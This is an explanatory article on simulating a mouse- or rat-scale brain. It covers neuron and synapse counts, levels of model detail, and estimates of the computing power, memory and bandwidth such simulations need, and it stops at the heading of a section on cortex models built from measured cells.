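# Simulating a Rodent Brain as a Step Toward Neuromorphic Hardware and General Intelligence

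## What a rodent-scale brain simulation is and why AI researchers care about it

A rodent-scale brain simulation is a computer model with about as many neurons as the brain of a mouse or rat, or as the cortex, its outer sheet. Neuroscientists build such models to test ideas about how brains work. Some AI researchers follow the effort because rodent brains use very little energy and learn well, and a working copy might show how they do both, in a form that engineers could use in computer chips and learning algorithms.

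"Rodent-scale" describes only a model's size. Two models with 70 million neurons each can differ in how they represent a neuron, where their wiring came from and whether they can learn.

### Neurons, synapses and wiring

A neuron is a cell that carries signals. It receives them from other neurons mainly through its dendrites, a tree of fine branches, and sends them to others through its axon, a long fibre that branches near its targets. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts below the outside. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and runs the length of the axon. One spike from a neuron looks much like the next, so what matters is which neurons fire and when. Most neurons fire rarely. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025)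 gives a range for mice from below 0.001 spikes a second to 50 or more. Energy budgets for rodent cortex are based on an assumed average of 4 spikes a second.

A synapse is the junction where an axon meets the next cell. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a small amount of a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and shifts the receiving neuron's voltage. Excitatory synapses shift the voltage towards the threshold, inhibitory synapses shift it away, and stronger synapses shift it more. A synaptic event is the delivery of one spike across one synapse, and engineers often compare brains with chips by the energy each event uses.

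Synaptic strengths change with use. Some changes fade within seconds and others last for years. Neurons also grow new synapses and prune old ones. Neuroscientists call all these changes plasticity and regard it as the main physical basis of learning. A brain model that leaves out the lasting changes is a frozen-weight model, which can respond to input but cannot learn from it.

A connectome is a map of the synaptic connections between neurons. To make one, researchers usually cut a chemically preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices under an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading. The map shows the wiring but little of the chemistry that determines how strongly each synapse acts.

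### How many neurons and synapses

Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compiled neuron counts that were all made with the same method, which breaks brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, stains the nuclei that belong to neurons and counts a sample. She also estimated how much energy each brain uses. The power figures below are her estimates, converted from calories per day to watts.

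| | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex, with hippocampus | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 71 million | 13 million | 0.4 kcal a day (about 0.02 watts) |
| Rat | 200 million | 31 million | 1.2 kcal a day (about 0.06 watts) |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion | 516 kcal a day (about 25 watts) |

A mouse brain has far more neurons than a mouse cortex because most of them, about 52 million by Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for helping coordinate movement. The cortex count also depends on which regions are included. In *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos (2013) left out the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and found 5.05 million neurons in one hemisphere, or about 10 million in both.

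The neuron count also depends on the strain of mouse. *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* gives 50.5 million neurons for the common laboratory strain C57BL/6, while earlier work using the same technique found about 70 million in Swiss mice. The human figure of 86 billion is no more certain. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced it to four male brains and calculated that a sample of four can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. He also cited a study of five female brains that implies 61 to 73 billion.

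Errors in the neuron count matter little to a modeller. An error of a third changes the amount of computation by about a third, while the choice of how to represent each neuron can change it by a factor of thousands.

Synapses are harder to count, and every large total comes from multiplying a density by a volume. *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome* multiplies a measured density of 0.72 synapses per cubic micrometre by a volume of 123.2 cubic millimetres to estimate 88.7 billion synapses in the mouse neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex. That is roughly 10,000 synapses per neuron. The largest piece of mouse brain with a dense wiring map, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, provides a rough check. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses that software detected, and the same synapse density across the whole neocortex would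 give 64 billion.

The number of synapses in a whole mouse brain can be estimated only to an order of magnitude. In *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*, Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020) counted synapses directly in a few thousand cubic micrometres of hippocampus. They then used the ratio between those counts and the number of glowing spots in light-microscope images to estimate minimum densities in more than a hundred other regions. By these estimates, the cortex was among the densest regions, and the cerebellum and brainstem were among the sparsest. Applying the neocortical density of 0.72 synapses per cubic micrometre to the whole brain, which is 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, gives around 300 billion synapses. Accounting for the sparse regions would lower that figure. But the hippocampal samples, which left out cell bodies and blood vessels,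 held about 2.1 excitatory synapses per cubic micrometre, three times the density assumed for the neocortex. A rat brain weighs over four times as much as a mouse brain, so at equal density it would hold more than a trillion synapses.

The human brain is usually estimated to have about 100 trillion synapses. *On human nanoscale synaptome* explains that such totals come from multiplying the average number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halving the result to avoid counting each synapse once for each of the two neurons it connects. An error in either average causes a proportional error in the total.

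### Levels of detail

The simplest model neuron in wide use that produces spikes is a point neuron, which has no shape or size. It adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. The standard version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and one equation describes it:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here *V* is the neuron's voltage, *V*<sub>rest</sub> the voltage it returns to without input, *I* the current flowing in through its synapses, *R* the electrical resistance of its membrane and *τ* a time constant that sets how quickly the effect of past input fades. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest, and the second is the input, which drives it away. When *V* reaches the threshold, the model records a spike, sends it to every neuron downstream and resets *V*.

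For example, a neuron might have a resting and reset voltage of −70 millivolts, a threshold of −55, a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a resistance of 100 megaohms. A steady current of 0.1 nanoamperes raises the voltage by at most 10 millivolts, to −60, so the neuron never fires. Twice that current would raise the voltage to −50 if there were no threshold. Instead, the voltage crosses the threshold after 20 × ln(20/5), or about 28 milliseconds, and resets. This cycle repeats, producing about 36 spikes a second. In a network of these neurons, called a spiking neural network, *I* is the sum of the spikes arriving at that moment, each weighted by the strength of its synapse. The computer updates every neuron at every small step of simulated time.

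A point neuron leaves out where on the dendrites an input lands, although in a real cell two inputs close together on one branch can have a different effect from the same two inputs far apart. A multicompartment neuron captures some of this. The modeller divides the cell into connected segments, gives each its own voltage and computes the current that flows between neighbours, usually with further equations for the ion channels, the pores in the membrane that open and close to produce the spike. A team using the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku modelled the whole mouse cortex at this level of detail. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, puts the number of parameters in a single model neuron at hundreds in simple cases and often millions in detailed ones.

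*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of the mind to quantum interactions. Spiking networks are level 4 and compartment models are level 5. Below them come the concentrations of small molecules, then proteins and gene expression, then protein complexes, and then single molecules. At finer levels, a modeller needs more computing power and data but less understanding, because the physics of a membrane is far better known than the function of a brain area.

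How much detail a brain model needs depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which holds when events at a small scale affect the larger scale only in some summarised way. Computers have it, so a programmer can work with bits and ignore the currents in the transistors, but turbulent fluids don't. If brains have it at the level of the synapse, a model can replace all the chemistry inside each synapse with a simple rule. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants guessed that levels 4 to 6 would be detailed enough for a human brain, though two suspected that protein complexes or their distribution within the cell might matter, at least in early models. Nobody has since measured which level is needed. Eighteen years after the workshop, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question of which biological details are necessary among the field's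 central unsolved problems.

Detail also slows a simulation down. The real-time factor is the number of seconds of computing needed to simulate one second of brain activity, so a factor below 1 means faster than biology. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a network of 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, with a real-time factor of 120, according to Schons. At that speed, five minutes of activity takes ten hours to simulate. This is tolerable for studying brief activity patterns, but it severely limits studies of learning, because a single day of experience would take four months.

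### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished simulation from emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues kept the distinction in 2025. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. More formally, a brain can be described as a state, a rule that turns the present state and input into the next state, and a rule that turns the state into output. A model is a simulation if it gives matching output from matching input, whatever happens inside it. It is an emulation only if its rule for producing the next state is also the same, allowing for a change of notation.

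Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely invent one, because the diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation of the writer would recall the memory or report that there was none.

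People use the word "simulation" more loosely than the definitions allow. Schons describes large language models as successful brain simulations in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, but in *Building Brains on a Computer* he says they are not brain simulators because their architecture is so different. A network of 70 million randomly wired neurons reproduces nothing a mouse does, so by the strict definition it is not even a simulation of a mouse. Everybody still calls such runs simulations, so "rodent-scale simulation" has to be read as meaning only a model the size of a rodent brain.

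The standard for emulation is much higher. Schons, who led the 2025 survey, asks for a verified wiring diagram of every neuron, multicompartment neurons, several cell types (including non-neural ones), growth and pruning of connections, interacting chemical signalling systems, millisecond timing and a virtual body. No model of a rodent brain comes close to meeting these requirements.

### From a simulated brain to better AI

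AI researchers are interested first in how little power brains use, shown in the last column of the table above. A mouse finds its way around, remembers where it met danger and adapts to new surroundings on a fiftieth of a watt, while one graphics processor in a data centre draws hundreds of watts. According to Schons, a fruit fly uses 0.014 kilocalories in its whole life of about sixty days, as much as a modern AI model consumes in a tenth of a second. These comparisons show that flexible behaviour is possible with very little energy, but they don't measure how much more efficient brains are, because the animals and the machines perform different tasks.

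Neuromorphic chips are designed to share some of the brain's energy efficiency. In a conventional computer, the processor and the main memory are separate, and moving numbers between them takes time and energy. A synapse both stores its strength and applies it in the same place. Neuromorphic chips usually imitate this by putting memory beside the circuits that compute. They also usually communicate by spikes, so a silent neuron can in principle use very little energy.

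The expectation that simulating a rodent brain would speed up AI then rests on three links:

1. Researchers simulate a rodent brain.
2. The simulation reveals principles of how brains compute and learn.
3. Those principles improve chips or learning algorithms.

All three have to hold, and it is easy to skip from the first to the third. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves supply the main reason to doubt the second. Their roadmap assumes that researchers can copy a brain without understanding it, using only a database of its parts and the local rules by which they interact. The behaviour would emerge when the model ran. They accept that researchers could therefore know every component and interaction without learning how these give rise to intelligence. So the assumption that makes a simulation feasible also weakens the case that anybody would learn much from it.

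One argument for simulating a brain is that a running model is far better to experiment on than an animal. Current microscopes can follow about a million neurons in a living mouse, roughly 1 percent of its brain, and at that scale they take only about two images a second. In a model, the experimenter can read every voltage, delete any cell and rerun the same moment repeatedly. Schons regards this mix of easy manipulation and biological realism as the special advantage of emulations. The argument is good but limited, because it depends on the model being realistic and because access alone does not produce explanations. Researchers can already read every number inside a large language model and still cannot explain most of what it does.

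Claims in the literature that principles learned from brains will lead to better machines are mostly hopes. *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens*, a study of how to image a whole mouse brain, mentions that the brain's wiring could help in designing learning systems and neuromorphic computers that are as efficient as brains and as tolerant of failed components. Schons compares studying brains to searching plants for drugs, on the grounds that evolution has already developed general-purpose algorithms. Zanichelli and colleagues report a separate hope that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values. Schons started from a version of that idea but now holds it less firmly because AI is advancing so quickly.

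Useful principles do not have to come from simulating a complete brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expected neuromorphic engineering to benefit from partial results, and a principle might also come from an ordinary experiment on a few hundred cells. The claim worth testing is therefore that simulating a whole rodent brain would yield useful principles sooner than other methods would.

### Five achievements under one name

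People use "simulating a brain" for at least five different achievements:

- Running a network of the right size. This takes computers and software, and the wiring can be guesswork. The Fudan team inferred theirs from an MRI scan, which cannot resolve single cells, and gave each neuron 600 synapses on average, five to ten times too few.
- Mapping the wiring. For the mouse, the largest dense map covers about 0.2 percent of the brain. A map is data and does not run until somebody adds equations and parameters.
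- Matching recorded activity. Schons's guide cites a 2020 model of about 52,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, whose builders adjusted its connections until its firing resembled recordings from live animals.
- Reproducing learning and behaviour. This needs lasting plasticity and some kind of body, and when Schons wrote his guide in October 2025 no rodent brain model controlled a simulated body.
- Extracting a usable principle, meaning a rule or design that still works after an engineer removes it from the brain it came from.

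Matching a brain in neuron count, wiring or activity is little evidence that a simulation matches it in the other two. The Fudan network has a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, but its wiring is less accurate than that of a fly model built from a real connectome. A model with the wrong connections can still match an animal's average firing rates, because many different parameter settings may fit the same recordings. Even with a perfect wiring map, researchers would still have to estimate the strengths of the synapses.

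Sandberg and Bostrom define levels of success that correspond roughly to mapping, activity and behaviour. They start with a parts list and a complete scan, move up to a model that shows brain-like states such as deep sleep, and end with one that has the full behaviour and learning capacity of its species. No level requires extracting a principle, because their criteria place little weight on understanding. AI researchers want such a principle, and a team could reach every level without finding one.

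## Calculations of the computing power and memory needed

Before building a brain simulation, researchers can estimate the computation it needs by counting its parts and multiplying by the work each part requires. The usual unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The machine must also store the state of every synapse in memory and move it to the arithmetic units and back. For a mouse brain, storing and moving this data is usually harder than doing the calculations.

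### A mouse brain, step by step

The most straightforward simulator is clock-driven. It divides time into short steps, typically of 0.1 milliseconds, and updates every neuron and every synapse at every step, whether or not anything has happened there. Three formulas give its cost when it runs at the speed of biology:

$$C = f\,(N c_N + S c_S), \qquad M = N b_N + S b_S, \qquad B = f M$$

*C* is the computing power in FLOP/s, *M* is the memory in bytes, and *B* is the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the machine has to read each second. *N* and *S* are the numbers of neurons and synapses, *f* is the number of steps per second, *c* is the number of operations per step for one neuron or synapse, and *b* is the number of bytes each one occupies. Running the simulation at a tenth of biological speed cuts *C* and *B* to a tenth but leaves *M* unchanged.

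Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing requirements of two models, both with fixed synaptic weights. The simple model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, each of which needs only 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. The moderate model gives every neuron five compartments and uses the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the opening and closing of ion channels. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which each spike uses up part of a limited pool of neurotransmitter that then refills.

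In the data behind the moderate model, each neuron requires 3.45 million FLOP/s and each synapse 80,000. At 10,000 steps per second, that is 345 operations per step for a neuron (69 per compartment) and 8 for a synapse. Each synapse also takes 16 bytes of memory, enough for four 32-bit numbers, such as three changing quantities and the address of the receiving neuron. A model that also stored a separate strength and transmission delay for every synapse would need more than 16 bytes for each.

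A mouse has about 70 million neurons. The estimates below assume 100 billion synapses, a round figure that is probably low. The computing power and memory needed for synapses rise in proportion to their number, so 300 billion synapses would triple both.

- Neurons: 70 million × 3.45 million = 2.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s.
- Synapses: 100 billion × 80,000 = 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, or 97 percent of the total.
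- Memory: 100 billion × 16 bytes = 1.6 terabytes. The neurons add only about 6 gigabytes, assuming four 32-bit variables per compartment.
- Bandwidth: 1.6 terabytes × 10,000 steps = 16 petabytes a second, for reading alone.

The Nvidia H100, a graphics processor common in AI data centres, performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and reads that memory at about 3 terabytes a second. The simulation would need 123 H100s for the arithmetic and 20 for the memory capacity, but about 5,300 for the memory bandwidth.

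Memory bandwidth limits the simulation more than arithmetic speed does, because the model performs only 8 operations for every 16 bytes it fetches, or half an operation per byte. An H100 can perform about 22 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so its arithmetic units would be idle about 98 percent of the time. Even if careful programming let the chip read nine out of ten values from its small on-chip memory, the simulation would still need more than 500 processors.

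Advertised chip speeds overstate how fast a brain simulation can run. Zanichelli and colleagues compare brain models with a cluster of 100,000 H100s called Colossus, which they credit with 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. That figure assumes the dense matrix multiplication used in AI, for which the chips have special circuits. A brain simulation is sparse and irregular and can't use those circuits, so it would run at about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s on the same cluster. The moderate model of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, needs twice that speed.

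### Updating only when a spike arrives

Most of this computation is unnecessary. If a neuron fires once a second, its synapses receive a spike in only one of every 10,000 steps, and in the other 9,999 the computer just calculates their predictable recovery. An event-driven simulator skips those steps by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, using a single calculation to cover all the time since the previous spike.

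This is possible because the recovery follows a known formula. If *x* is the fraction of the neurotransmitter pool that is available and *τ* is the time constant of recovery, then after a quiet interval Δ*t*:

$$x(t+\Delta t) = 1 - \bigl(1 - x(t)\bigr)\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

Suppose a spike uses half of a full pool, *τ* is 800 milliseconds and the next spike comes a second later. By then the pool has recovered to 1 − 0.5 × e<sup>−1.25</sup>, or 86 percent, of its full level. A clock-driven program needs 10,000 small updates to reach the same answer.

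A Tsodyks–Markram synapse has three quantities that decay in this way. Computing all three, applying the effect of the new spike and looking up the target takes roughly 100 operations per event, about twelve times as many as a clock step. But at one spike a second there are 10,000 clock steps for every event, so the arithmetic for synapses falls by a factor of 800, to 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s.

The neurons need as much arithmetic as before, because the Hodgkin–Huxley equations have no such shortcut and must still be solved at every step. Neurons now account for 96 percent of the arithmetic, and the total falls only 33-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven synapses to save several orders of magnitude even when the neurons remain clock-driven, but by their own figures for the computation per neuron and per synapse, the saving for a human brain must be less than 50-fold.

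| Limit | Clock-driven | Event-driven, one spike a second |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s: 123 H100s | 2.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s: 4 H100s |
| Memory capacity | 1.6 terabytes: 20 H100s | 1.6 terabytes: 20 H100s |
| Bandwidth for synapses | 16 petabytes a second: about 5,300 H100s | 6.4 terabytes a second: 2 H100s at full speed, 7 to 21 in practice |

The event-driven bandwidth assumes that each event moves 64 bytes. The practical range is higher than the ideal because spikes reach synapses scattered across memory, and scattered reads typically achieve 10 to 30 percent of a chip's full bandwidth. Fetching the neurons' state from memory at every step could add another 19 processors' worth of traffic. However, spikes take time to travel, so a program can advance each neuron by several steps before checking for new input, which removes most of that traffic.

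Memory capacity is therefore the tightest limit at one spike a second, and about 20 H100s would be enough in theory. This agrees with Zanichelli and colleagues' conclusion that a mouse brain needs a fairly small cluster. But the result depends on the firing rate. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses a range of 0.1 to 1 spike a second for human neurons, mainly because spikes use so much energy. At the 4 spikes a second assumed in energy budgets for rodent cortex, synaptic traffic would rise to 26 terabytes a second. With scattered reads, that would require 28 to 85 processors, and bandwidth would again be the tightest limit.

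### What the estimate leaves out

Learning would at least double the memory needed. A plastic synapse has to record its recent activity, and a reasonable estimate is about 32 bytes per synapse instead of 16, which brings the mouse brain to 3.2 terabytes and 40 processors. The extra arithmetic depends on the learning rule. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens when the order is reversed. This rule adds little arithmetic because the computer has to apply it only when spikes occur.

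Some other learning rules depend on the calcium level inside each synapse. Updating that level 100 times a second, by reading and writing one 4-byte number per synapse, would move 80 terabytes a second and use the full memory bandwidth of 27 processors. Updating it 10,000 times a second would take 2,700 processors and eliminate most of the benefit of event-driven updating. The choice of learning rule can therefore change the amount of hardware needed a hundredfold, and it is among the least settled parts of the biology.

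Storing each number in fewer bits would reduce the memory needed. Carlsmith cites evidence that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information and that a neuron's voltage is meaningful to 6 or 7 bits, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. Storing the three changing quantities in 16 bits each would cut the memory per synapse from 16 bytes to 10, and the frozen mouse would then need 13 processors. Deleting the weakest synapses would save more memory, but nobody has validated this for a biologically detailed simulation.

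Processors also have to exchange spikes, which limits how fast a simulation can run. With 20 H100s, each handles 3.5 million neurons and needs about 18 microseconds to advance them by one 100-microsecond step. Even if communication took no time, the simulated mouse brain would run only about five times faster than a real one. Adding processors would shorten the calculation but not the delay in sending messages between them, which is about a microsecond for a single round trip. A simulated mouse therefore could not go through years of experience in an afternoon.

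Hardware trends make the memory problem worse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. They report that El Capitan, a current American supercomputer, has about 42,400 times the arithmetic speed of Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 but only 540 times the memory capacity. They also cite a 2020 analysis which found that memory bandwidth and the delay between chips limited every type of neuron simulation examined, from point neurons to multicompartment ones.

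A simulation can use less memory by doing more arithmetic. In 2005, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a network with 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, about the size of a human brain, on a cluster of 27 processors. Storing the synaptic strengths would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so, as Carlsmith recounts, the program regenerated the wiring at every step instead. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. This method works only for wiring that a formula can produce, so a real connectome has to be stored. Even a bare list with a 4-byte address and a 1-byte strength for each of 100 billion synapses takes up half a terabyte, which requires the memory of seven H100s. By contrast, the arithmetic takes at most about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, a twentieth of what one H100 can do, for a mouse-sized network of the simplest neurons with event-driven synapses that just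 add their strength to the receiver's voltage.

### Estimates by level of detail

The estimates so far use nearly the same level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap shows how much that level matters. For each level, they multiplied the number of things to track by the operations per update and the updates per second. They estimated that a mouse has 0.1 percent as many synapses as a human, and the last column multiplies their human figures by that ratio.

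| Level of detail | Human, FLOP/s | Human, terabytes | Mouse, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> | 50 | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| 4. Spiking network | 10<sup>18</sup> | 8,000 | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 5. Compartments and ion channels | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10,000 | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| 6. Concentrations of small molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> |
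| 7. Proteins | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 9. Distribution of complexes in the cell | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 10. Single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>40</sup> |

The El Capitan supercomputer performs about 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, many times what is needed to simulate a mouse brain at level 4. A level 5 simulation would need about six such machines, and a level 6 simulation would need thousands.

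The individual entries are rough. Carlsmith noticed that the one for spiking networks should be 10<sup>19</sup>, not 10<sup>18</sup>, because it multiplies 10<sup>15</sup> connections by 10 operations each and 1,000 steps a second. Level 5 has a similar problem. The table lists a thousand operations per compartment per millisecond, which gives 10<sup>21</sup>, but the total of 10<sup>22</sup> corresponds to a thousand per 0.1-millisecond step.

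Level 5 needs about 700 times as much computing power for a human brain as the moderate model of 2025, although both use compartments and ion channels. The roadmap assumes 10<sup>15</sup> compartments, one for every synapse, and a thousand operations per compartment at every step. The 2025 model has only five compartments per neuron, which add almost nothing to the total, and 170 trillion synapses, each needing 8 operations per step. The synapse count explains a factor of 6 and the operations per step a factor of 125. Models with the same kind of physics can therefore need very different amounts of computing power, depending on how finely the modeller divides the dendrites.

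### How much computing the brain's tasks require

Carlsmith wanted to know how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, given the right software. He was not trying to copy a brain. He compares the question to asking how many bricks would be enough to replace a steel bridge. Studying the steel bridge may show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not that so many are needed.

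His main calculation counts spikes arriving at synapses. A human brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike per second, for a total of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> arrivals per second. His low estimate allows one operation per arrival, to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. His high estimate allows 100, to cover the time course of the synaptic current and anything else the simple model omits. This gives a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is needed at less than 10 percent.

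Carlsmith checked this range in other ways. One is to estimate the computing power needed to imitate a part of the brain whose function engineers can already imitate, then scale that up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that imitating the retina takes a billion calculations a second, which he scaled up to 10<sup>14</sup> for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight because the retina may not be typical of the brain.

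Carlsmith also considered a limit from physics. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 10<sup>22</sup> bits a second. For a mouse brain, at 0.02 watts, the limit is about 10<sup>19</sup>. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks it unlikely that the brain's tasks need more FLOP/s than the limit allows. If he is right, levels 6 to 10 of the roadmap give the computing power needed to simulate the brain's chemistry, and most of that chemistry can't be doing separate computational work.

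Applied to a mouse with 100 billion synapses, Carlsmith's method gives 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, well within what one H100 can deliver. This estimate assumes software that does what a mouse does, which nobody has. Researchers who simulate a mouse brain to learn from it cannot plan on the low figure, because reaching it requires already knowing which details to leave out.

### How complicated is one neuron?

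For the low figures, Carlsmith assumes that determining whether a neuron fires takes little computation. The most direct challenge comes from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020). The researchers took a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large excitatory neuron of the cortex, fed it random synaptic input and trained artificial networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. A network with seven layers of 128 units explained 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage and predicted the timing of its spikes very accurately. *In the Spotlight*, published by the researchers' institute, ELSC, equates one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 artificial point neurons.

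They traced the difficulty to NMDA receptors. These channels open only when neurotransmitter is present and the local voltage is already raised, so neighbouring inputs on a branch can reinforce each other. When the researchers removed this voltage-dependent current from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

The seven-layer network needs a lot of computation because each layer takes in the previous 35 milliseconds of activity. By Carlsmith's count, it performs about 10 million multiply-and-add pairs per millisecond, or 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per cell, nearly 6,000 times as much as a five-compartment neuron. Simulating 70 million neurons this way would take 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. Arithmetic is the tightest limit here, but it is dense arithmetic, which AI chips do best, so about 1,400 H100s running at full speed could handle it.

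This is good evidence that dendrites can do more than add up their inputs, but weak evidence that a brain simulation needs so much arithmetic. The researchers describe their network as an upper bound and expect that a smaller one might work. They imitated a model of a cell rather than a living one, and required millisecond precision that the brain may not use. Carlsmith adds that a system that takes a large computer to predict, such as a hurricane, can't necessarily do that computer's work.

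The structure of dendrites is another reason to expect them to need less computation. A dendrite is a tree, so each branch can combine only the inputs that land on it. Carlsmith gives the example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs. Treating it as a point takes 1,010 operations: 1,000 additions and 10 for the decision to fire. Splitting it into ten branches, each with its own decision, raises the total only to 1,120. Even one decision for every input would multiply the total by only about 11.

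But that comparison assumes that the program processes every input at every step. In an event-driven simulation, the additions are rare, so recomputing 100 or 1,000 dendritic branches at every step could increase the total computation by a similar factor. Carlsmith regards dendrites as the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require.

### Where the spread comes from

Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a mouse brain, without modeling its chemistry, range from 10<sup>10</sup> to more than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. Changing one assumption at a time accounts for the whole range.

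| Change in assumption | Factor | FLOP/s for a mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Start: 0.1 spikes a second, one operation per arrival | | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Raise the firing rate to 1 spike a second | 10 | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Spend 100 operations on each arrival | 100 | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Add five-compartment neurons, updated 10,000 times a second | 25 | 2.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Update synapses at every step too | 33 | 8.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
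| Replace each neuron with the seven-layer network | 170 | 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

Of these factors, the firing rate can be settled by better recordings. The factor of 33 comes only from programming, since both methods solve the same equations. The rest, a factor of more than 400,000, depends on how much of the activity inside synapses and neurons a simulation has to reproduce. The roadmap's level 5 figure for a mouse, 10<sup>19</sup>, is even higher, but a factor of ten in it comes only from assuming 10<sup>12</sup> synapses instead of 10<sup>11</sup>.

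Determining the necessary level of detail takes experiments, not just counting. The experiments have to test whether a simplified model does what the real circuit does, but in most of the brain nobody knows what a given circuit is for. Researchers therefore test models on how well they predict spikes. Carlsmith reports that simple models correctly predict 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, and up to 100 percent for some inhibitory neurons. In those tests, though, the experimenters injected current into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites. It is also unclear how good 80 percent is. As Carlsmith points out, a program could predict many of the sounds and pauses in a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

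Experts tend to rely on a default assumption when the evidence doesn't settle how much biological detail is needed. Some start from simple models and ask for proof that they need more detail, while others start from the full biology and ask for proof that any of it can be left out. Carlsmith suspects that much of their disagreement comes from this choice, and says that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards the low estimates.

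The worm *C. elegans* is the clearest case where computing power is not the obstacle. At the moderate model's rate, its 302 neurons would need about a billion FLOP/s, which an ordinary laptop can supply. Its wiring map dates from 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Five years later, Zanichelli and colleagues could report only models that reproduce specific behaviours.

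## Simulations of rodent cortex built from measured cells

Even with enough computing power, a modeller has to specify millions of neurons and billions of synapses, and experimenters have measured only a tiny sample of either. One approach is to measure that sample carefully and use rules to extend it to the rest of the tissue. The resulting models use multicompartment neurons with realistic branches. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* describes an early one with 3,560 neurons of seven types, which produced sleep rhythms and epileptic bursts but left out plasticity and many kinds of cell. Its builders considered it an extremely preliminary step and hoped for more detail. By 2025, the largest model of this kind had 9 million neurons.

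### How researchers build such a model

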